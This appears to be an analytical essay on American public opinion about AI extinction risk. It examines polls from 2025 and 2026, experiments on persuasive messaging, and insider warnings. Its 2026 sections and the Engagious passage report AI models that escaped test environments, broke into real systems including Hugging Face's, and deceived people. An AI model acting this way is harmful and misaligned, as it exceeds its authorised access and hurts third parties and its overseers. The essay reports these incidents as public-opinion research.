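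On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as they had in 2023, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The signatories also included people who agree on very little else, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, Susan Rice, a senior adviser to Obama and Biden, and Prince Harry.

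The signatories gave up the industry's endorsement to make a demand that would bind it. Like the 2023 statement, though, theirs was short and left out the difficult part. Nobody has a test that separates superintelligence from a merely better model, and it is unclear how scientists could agree that a system is safe before anyone has built one. The requirement for public buy-in was new. Under it, companies would need public consent as well as safety, which made measuring public opinion much more important.

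### The poll in which most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity

The day after the statement came out, YouGov began a survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo. In that survey, 53% thought it likely that "AI will destroy humanity" (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). 20% said "very likely" and 34% said "somewhat likely", which don't add up to 53% because of rounding.

The Yahoo and YouGov figure is much higher than the 22% of Americans who told Rethink Priorities in April 2023 that extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. Most of the difference probably comes from the question. Yahoo and YouGov asked what would happen "at some point in the future", which sets no time limit, and the results show no "not sure" answers. Worry had also risen since 2023. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race grew even during 2025, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in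 their own industry.

The statement was also the last of five predictions, and respondents tended to call all five likely, including that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can (64%), help to cure cancer and stop climate change (60%), become so advanced that humans could no longer control it (63%), and "never surpass human intelligence" (61%). The last two percentages add up to 124, so at least 24% of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone could hold both views by thinking that an AI no smarter than humans could still escape our control. More likely, many people agreed with each statement because it sounded plausible when they read it.

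Just before this, the same people had said what effect they expected AI to have on humanity as a whole. Only 47% answered "mostly negative", so at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

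## 2026: AI incidents, warnings from insiders and the polls that followed

At the beginning of June 2026, only about 2% of American voters both expected AI to end humanity and put it among their top two political issues, according to the poll that Jain reported. Most of the 6% who ranked AI that high must therefore have been thinking of something else, such as jobs. Over the next four months, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, and several of the people building the models said publicly that AI might kill everyone.

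### Models outside the test environment

Developers test dangerous abilities such as hacking on isolated computers, where a model can attack mock targets without hurting anyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had escaped these test environments and entered real systems without authorisation, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one model attacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face.

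Both sides of the older dispute could find support in these incidents. Sceptics had expected developers to learn about bad behaviour from small failures and correct it, and the developers did notice these failures and respond. But the developers had built the test environments to contain this behaviour, and the models still reached real companies. The incidents are weaker evidence on whether trained systems have lasting aims, because a model set to find ways into computers may simply have found more of them than its testers expected.

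In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. People could sign the letter even if they disagreed about when to use those tools.

Accounts of what the companies did next differ. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC7 San Francisco, reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Nolan writes that they took steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter. Whatever they paused, development soon continued. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best model it had released.

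### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 or 8 September (Nolan says Monday, the Associated Press says Tuesday), he announced on X that he was leaving. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed no rival would be as careful as they were, so they felt they had to get there first.

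ABC7 San Francisco reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. If that figure comes from the site's own counter, it is the number of times the posts appeared on a screen, which is much higher than the number of people who read them.

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

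Hubinger's figure is close, as Nolan says, to the 10% median that AI Impacts got in 2022 when it asked researchers about extinction through loss of control. But that question had no deadline. Someone who sees a 10% chance over all future time could easily put the chance for the next ten years at 1% or less, so Hubinger was much more alarmed than the typical respondent.

Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

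### Sincerity and salesmanship

People tend to believe a speaker who has something to lose by speaking. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with a convicted criminal. He persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for tougher ones.

This is a sensible way to judge a witness. A warning is stronger evidence of belief when people who believe it are much more likely to give it than people who don't. Suppose a company would warn of extinction in 60 cases out of 100 if its leaders were afraid, and in 40 if they only wanted attention. Hearing the warning then multiplies the odds that they are afraid by 1.5. If an employee would resign in public in 10 cases out of 100 when truly alarmed, and in 1 when not, the resignation multiplies the odds that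 the employee is alarmed by 10.

By this test, Coxon's warning counted for more than his former employers'. He gave up a job at a company that reportedly hoped to go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation near $2 trillion. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs but contradicted any investor who hoped the alignment problem was nearly solved. Amodei's case is harder to judge, because a company that slows down alone falls behind, but if all the leading companies slow down together, they keep their positions and the public hears that each of them has something very powerful.

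Coxon's departure also fits Kasperson and colleagues' description of resignations "in conscience" better than Hinton's did in 2023. Hinton praised Google as he left, whereas Coxon said that neither of his employers was acting responsibly.

A researcher who resigns shows that he believes the danger is real, but listeners still have to ask how he would know. Coxon had seen unreleased models and how his colleagues worked, which is relevant evidence, but nobody had seen the superintelligence he was warning about. Those who speak out are also a skewed sample, because in companies with thousands of employees a few will be alarmed enough to leave, while those who are content have no reason to post anything. The July letter and the two colleagues who backed Coxon make it harder to attribute the warning to one man's temperament. But Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about catastrophe,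 so its staff's worry is partly a result of who applied.

People who saw the warnings as marketing also had reasons. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and according to Nolan both were struggling to balance safety messages with marketing. The week Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Even Coxon's text promised systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight", and could pass for a sales pitch if one ignored who wrote it.

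The marketing theory does not explain the incidents well. Businesses do not want to hear that software they might buy may break into another company, and a developer that says its product got out may impress people but also risks lawsuits. The theory fits even less well with Coxon, who no longer had anything to sell. It better explains warnings from executives, who risk little by issuing them while they train the next model.

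In a September poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% called such statements marketing meant to make AI look more powerful or important. Later that month, only 24% told another pollster that they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because people who believe that AI leaders are building something they think might kill everyone have a reason to trust them less.

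### The polls of 2026

Those two results come from a run of polls taken within about three weeks of Coxon's post. The London firm Public First asked the questions about sincerity for *Politico*, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the figures. The result on trust is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. The run also includes CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey for *The Economist* reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Two YouGov surveys from the spring allow some comparison with earlier opinion. YouGov asked in March about technology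 in general, and YouGov (2026) asked a few weeks later how people felt about advances in AI.

| Date in 2026 | Pollster and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | YouGov, US adults | Concern that "a technology will cause the end of the human race" | 14% very and 26% somewhat concerned; 45% not |
| 31 March–2 April | YouGov, 1,099 adult citizens | Feelings about "advances in artificial intelligence" (any number) | 54% cautious, 47% concerned, 38% sceptical |
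| 13–15 September | Public First for *Politico*, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Published by 18 September | CBS News, Americans | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried that they will |
| 18–21 September | YouGov, US adults | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
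| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned; 25% not |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | Which is more concerning: people using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% people, 33% agents |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

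Newspapers reported the *Politico* result as "about two-thirds", though the three answers add up to 63%. Landymore's headline called the majority "terrified", but the reported questions did not measure terror. Without the people who chose "moderate", the total falls to 37%. A middle answer attracts people who are unsure. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that when Pew gave people the option of being equally concerned and excited about AI, 37% chose it.

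The word "could" also makes it easier to agree. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might still be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is hedged twice, and its question asks how concerned people are, which is ambiguous. Some people will answer according to how likely they think the outcome is, while others will answer according to how bad it would be and can call themselves very concerned about something they don't expect to happen.

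A comparison within 2026 suggests how much these details matter. In March, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That figure should have included everyone who feared that AI would do this, yet six months later 73% were concerned about AI. Either nearly a third of Americans changed their minds over the summer, or much of the difference comes from the questions.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes the second explanation more likely. When asked about AI causing the end of humanity, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives said they were concerned. A national figure of 73% would require moderates to be far more worried than either group. With YouGov's wording, the national figure was probably between 50% and 60%.

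Answers to questions about what to do depended just as much on how pollsters asked. When *Politico*'s pollster offered two options, 48% said that AI was already good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that more people preferred slowing development to stopping it. Many of the 48% who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. Fast development was unpopular however pollsters asked about it.

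Even larger majorities supported rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The second result is more informative because the question included a trade-off. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters in another survey, at the end of October, opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

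### Questions that pollsters had asked before

The September polls can't show by themselves that concern had risen. Most of the pollsters wrote their questions because of the news, so they had no earlier answers to compare with. They also polled people when the subject was most prominent. A few older questions give a better idea of the trend, though only one of them concerns extinction.

YouGov found in 2023 that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about AI ending humanity. By 2026 the liberal figure had risen 19 points to 61%, while the conservative figure had fallen one point to 44%. Around a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so the rise among liberals adds about five points to the national total. Some of the increase came before the summer of 2026, since YouGov had already found concern growing during 2025.

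Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% said more harm and 38% said more good (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). By the end of September 2026, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. Nearly all of that change had happened by 30 March, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that people were using AI more and liking it less. The escapes, the letter and Coxon's resignation all came between the March and September polls.

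The summer may still have had an effect, since a person can believe that AI might kill everyone in 2035 and still expect it to be useful in daily life until then. But if the news had made people dislike AI in general, and the affect heuristic were as strong as some of its supporters think, the answers about daily life should have changed too.

In Pew's longer-running series, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by August 2023. Roser gives the latest figure as 52% again, with 9% more excited than concerned. So nearly all the increase came in the months when ChatGPT was spreading and the first famous warnings appeared, and the national total has hardly moved since. But McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that concern among young adults had continued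 to rise, along with worry about jobs.

Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of American workers who feared technology could make their own job obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his work to driverless trucks. He then mentioned *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that". A pollster who asked him about either job loss or killer robots would have picked up some of his feeling about the other.

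### Incidents, insiders or party?

Even after a summer of news about models acting on their own, 52% of people in the Quinnipiac poll were more afraid of other people misusing AI, while 33% were more afraid of AI acting autonomously. If the escapes themselves had frightened people, autonomous AI would probably have been the greater fear. A third of the country is still a lot for a danger that had recently seemed to belong in films, but there is no earlier reading to show whether that share had grown.

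Kasperson and colleagues would have expected the incidents to cause alarm, but they would have expected the same of the trading accidents of 2010 and 2012, which caused little fear of AI. This time the companies themselves announced that an AI was responsible, and researchers such as Marks cited the break-ins as a sign of worse to come. In 2014 experts' statements seem to have changed opinion without any disaster, but in 2026 the experts' warnings and the incidents came at the same time, and no poll separates their effects. *Politico*'s poll came after both, and after Amodei's essay.

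Neither explanation accounts for the difference between liberals and conservatives, because Coxon's post and news of the escapes were available to everyone. Something must have made liberals respond more, or kept conservatives from responding.

| Question | Democrats, Harris voters or liberals | Republicans, Trump voters or conservatives | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least a moderate risk to humanity (*Politico*) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
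| Pause development (*Politico*) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Risks of AI very serious (*Economist*/YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

One obvious explanation for the partisan gap is that supporters of President Trump followed him, since he had played down the danger and opposed slowing development. The gap is wide on whether AI is developing too fast, which is partly a judgment of his government, and narrower on whether AI could destroy humanity. But a strong party cue should have had a larger effect. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the 17% of Americans who were almost certain came equally from both sides.

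Not many Republicans had noticed Trump taking a position on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation in AI, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety. Conservatives were also hearing from Musk, who had campaigned for Trump in 2024 and now endorsed a slowdown.

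(The wording matters here as well. Across all parties, 19% approved of Trump's AI policy in that poll and 52% disapproved. AP-NORC found 31% and 67%. The first poll let people say they were not sure, and 29% did.)

Liberals may have soured on AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats cared much more than Republicans about AI's environmental harm, and industry leaders had grown close to a president liberals disliked. Through the affect heuristic, anger about data centres or billionaires could also raise concern about human survival. That would fit a rise that began before the summer and happened on one side only, and Kahan's nanotechnology experiment gives reason to expect it. A direct test would require asking the same people about both the anger and the concern over time, and I know of no poll that has done so.

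### How companies and governments responded

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that by October the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In 2023, executives had complained to Max Tegmark that no company could pause alone. A joint slowdown would address that complaint, but it would require rivals to trust one another or a government to enforce it.

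Trump resisted because he thought China would gain an advantage, but voters found this argument less persuasive. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not see why "they're doing it" should settle the matter. The Democrats had not won people over either. In Labow's summary, 23% trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

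## Experiments on which messages change minds

By the time of the September 2026 polls, Americans had heard about Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and models escaping their test environments. Any of these could have made people more worried, and a poll can't separate their effects.

Researchers can test whether a warning changes minds by randomly assigning volunteers to read the warning, something else, or nothing, and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads pessimists, programmers and science fiction fans about evenly across the groups, so if those who read the warning end up more worried, the warning is probably the cause. The size of the effect is the average answer in the warning group minus the average in the comparison group.

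The groups have to be large for this to work. With 50 people in each, luck can easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. With 1,000 in each, it can produce a gap of about four points. Many tests of messages about AI are small, and several have no comparison group and only compare the same people's answers before and after the message. People may then change their answers because they can guess what the researchers hope to see.

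### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

From about 2016, critics complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into steps. According to critics, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent, which keeps people from dealing with present harms. Each step is open to doubt, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and more investment need not make anyone forget about biased software. Even so, according to the paper, warnings could distract people if they are very abstract, concern only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly play down current harms.

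Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract ordinary readers from the harms AI causes now. Between February and June 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

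One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Another read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not vary between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no such result.

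| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who had read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines don't seem to have distracted them from present harms. Five of the six effects on ratings of those harms were positive, though most were small enough to be chance. In every group, people still thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

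The exception, −0.42, is the largest number in the table. It could be a real effect, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity might well feel that a biased hiring program matters less. It could also be luck, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many, a few will look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard for reliability (a p-value of 0.051, when the limit is 0.05), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Judging by its p-value, the third study's figure of +0.11 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

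Rating scales are also a weak test of whether one danger distracts from another, because a reader can give both eight out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the finding about individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The warnings probably don't make the public forget about discrimination, as some critics think, but they may still divert research grants and legislators' time, and an experiment on newspaper readers can't settle that.

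### Four hundred words of good or bad news

In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues tested a message about as short as a headline, a single sentence warning that AI could, among other things, "spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 58% of those who read neither.

Longer texts seem to change minds more. For an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025, researchers wrote two mock news articles of just over 400 words. One covered AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety, education and daily life, and the other its risks in the same areas. In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 Americans, who read one of the articles or, in the control group, only a short definition of AI. Everyone answered on seven-point scales right after reading. The changes below are relative to the control group.

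| Opinion | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care and so on | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Trust that science solves problems | No clear change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

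Bad news about AI changed people's views two to three times as much as good news did. Slovic found a similar pattern with news about a nuclear plant. The bad news also reduced people's trust in science in general, although the article was only about AI. This is a drawback for anyone who wants the public to listen to scientists who warn about AI.

The true effects may differ slightly, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article. The control group had no article, so some inattentive people remained in it. The article on risks dealt mainly with everyday dangers such as errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots. The experiment shows that reading a page about such dangers can increase support for regulation somewhat, but not that reading a page about extinction would.

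### Fear and hope

An Oxford master's student, who posted her dissertation results online as Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful version covered only the danger, the hopeful one emphasised promising work on reducing it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

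The fearful article increased both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause more than the other two did. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were too small to be reliable.

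The article that frightened people most did not raise support for regulation any more than one that frightened them less. Johanna's explanation is that readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work. That makes sense, because people who are terrified but doubt that regulation would work have little reason to support it. But someone who has just read that experts are making good progress may see less need for a pause.

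Her evidence for the explanation is weaker than her evidence for the effects. She assigned the articles at random but could not randomize who found them credible, and people who already liked regulation may have been readier to believe an article that recommended it. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could be responsible. She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

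She also asked whether people intended to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Both the fearful and the hopeful article strengthened these intentions slightly. She did not check whether anyone followed through.

### News reports and a packet about doom

The Existential Risk Observatory used real news items. In the first round, in December 2022, it gave 500 Americans and Dutch people one of ten articles or videos, with 50 people assigned to each. Before and after, it asked them to list three possible causes of human extinction, as it usually did, and to estimate the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century. Afterwards, 40% of participants named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, and the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

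In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. AI rose on 52% of participants' lists after an item from *The Economist*. The figure was 48% for each of the items from CNN, CNBC and *Time*, and about 30% for an article and a video from Fox News. The *Time* item, an article by Yudkowsky that called for shutting down AI development, produced the biggest rise in the average estimate, 11 points. On a scale from 0 to 10, concern rose by 1.5 points after the items from *The Economist* and CNN, but by less than one point after those from Fox.

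The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the other outlets compared, while 55% and 62% trusted Fox in its two surveys. This may be true, but the items also differed in length, argument and speaker. For instance, the CNN item featured Stuart Russell, while the Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns. With 50 people per item, *The Economist*'s lead over CNN amounts to two people.

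The list of extinction events has a more basic problem as a measure of persuasion. People who have just read about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI when asked again to name three things that might cause human extinction. This shows that the article brought the idea to mind, but readers may have forgotten it within days. The Observatory had no control group and did not check whether the effect lasted.

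A more recent study suggests that a warning can turn people against AI without convincing them of its main point. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as calling a model "smart" or writing about how it "thinks", changes what readers believe. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned Americans to read packets of seven or eight pages, some with such wording and some without. Among 718 people who passed a reading test, the wording made little or no difference to most opinions.

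Another 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, as the researchers called it, which contained three excerpts about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Hou and colleagues compared people's answers from before and after the reading using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for a fall in the belief that AI is good for society, and 37 for a fall in confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the belief that humans might lose control of AI.

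The affect heuristic would predict something like this, since the packet clearly made people feel worse about AI overall. But the result on loss of control may be inconclusive only because 97 people are too few. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after, so some of the change, or lack of it, may come from the questions. They asked the same question about AI's overall effect on society both times, so that result is the most trustworthy.

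### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, answered counter-arguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took audience questions for 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 of the about 180 people who came completed both surveys.

Audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the average, using each range's midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The change depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the subject beforehand.

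| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is plausible, because people who have already heard the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. It also fits Severin Field's experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which AI experts barely changed their views after reading a few pages. But two of the ten self-described experts account for the whole fall in the last row, and Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People astonished by the talk might well have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which alone would make "newcomers" look easier to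 persuade.

The study has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of spending an hour among worried people and then seeing the same questions again. The survey's anonymity reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Most importantly, the respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate at the start was about 50%, ten times the median AI researcher's in 2023, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the public would respond.

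The audience also became more confident in its estimates, especially the people who had known little, whose confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than getting confused. But an eloquent speaker who was wrong could produce the same increase, and an hour is not long to become sure about a question on which experts disagree.

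The results do help with a question the book's reviewers left open, whether people can reject its certainty and still want action. After the event, 96% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 93%, and 35% put the risk below 40%. At least 31% of the audience must therefore have thought that Soares was probably wrong about the outcome but agreed with him about the priority.

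### Arguments, counter-arguments and messengers

Soares faced objections on stage, but most of the texts in these experiments came without any. Outside a survey, people usually hear both sides. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a series of informal polls of about 570 Americans that give some idea of how people respond when they do. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of ten arguments for worrying, and estimated the chance again.

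In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counter-arguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, and seven raised it. In the main poll of 500 people, which had no counter-arguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, a gap at least that large between the shares raising and lowering their estimates would still occur about one time in 16.

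The main poll also included an eleventh argument as a control. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did poorly at raising estimates, but so did several real arguments. Many participants were evidently reacting to being given any argument, or not reading closely. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who answered in other ways, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice.

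The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners rely on constantly, did worst of all. One good explanation, from a reader of the results, is that it may have led participants to think experts were less worried than the participants themselves were. The argument mentioned that experts give extinction a chance of, for example, 5%, but participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. A person who had just said 20% would have a reason to lower their estimate after reading the experts' figure.

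Experts can persuade people in other circumstances. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI. Campaigners can't honestly use such a message about extinction because experts have no consensus on the risk, and accurately quoting the experts' median estimate may reassure people.

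Most of the messengers in the news in 2026 were company leaders and their employees. On 28 and 29 July, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

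For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked into Hugging Face's systems and deceived people. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe had sounded like conjecture in July, but now it seemed plausible to conservatives as well. In the new script, Engagious also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by bringing up *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* themselves. Films had helped people dismiss the danger for years, but these participants seem to have used them to describe something they had just been told was real.

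This is suggestive evidence on whether incidents or insiders did more to change opinion in 2026. It may also help explain why conservatives' concern about extinction had not risen in YouGov's surveys, since an incident can't persuade people who never hear of it. But Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random and does not report how many took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. A proper test would give the executives' warning to a random half of a large sample and the Hugging Face story to the other half on the same day.

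### Jobs and children first, extinction last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested which messages would make people act, whereas the studies so far mostly measured what people believed or how worried they were. The Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public awareness of AI's risks, ran the test with the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and published the results in November.

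The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four messages at a time, drawn at random, and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, and each message came up about 3,500 times in all. A message that people picked equally often as most and least motivating scored zero. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high mark.

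Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent, with all three doing well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and inequality and mental health did worse. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered that theme's average. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. Its best rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

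The researchers conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can't show this because it only ranks 18 messages against one another. A message's rank, whether first or last, doesn't show whether it would lead people to demonstrate. The study had no control group and did not observe whether participants signed or wrote anything. The researchers' focus groups also give some reason to doubt the top-ranked message. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

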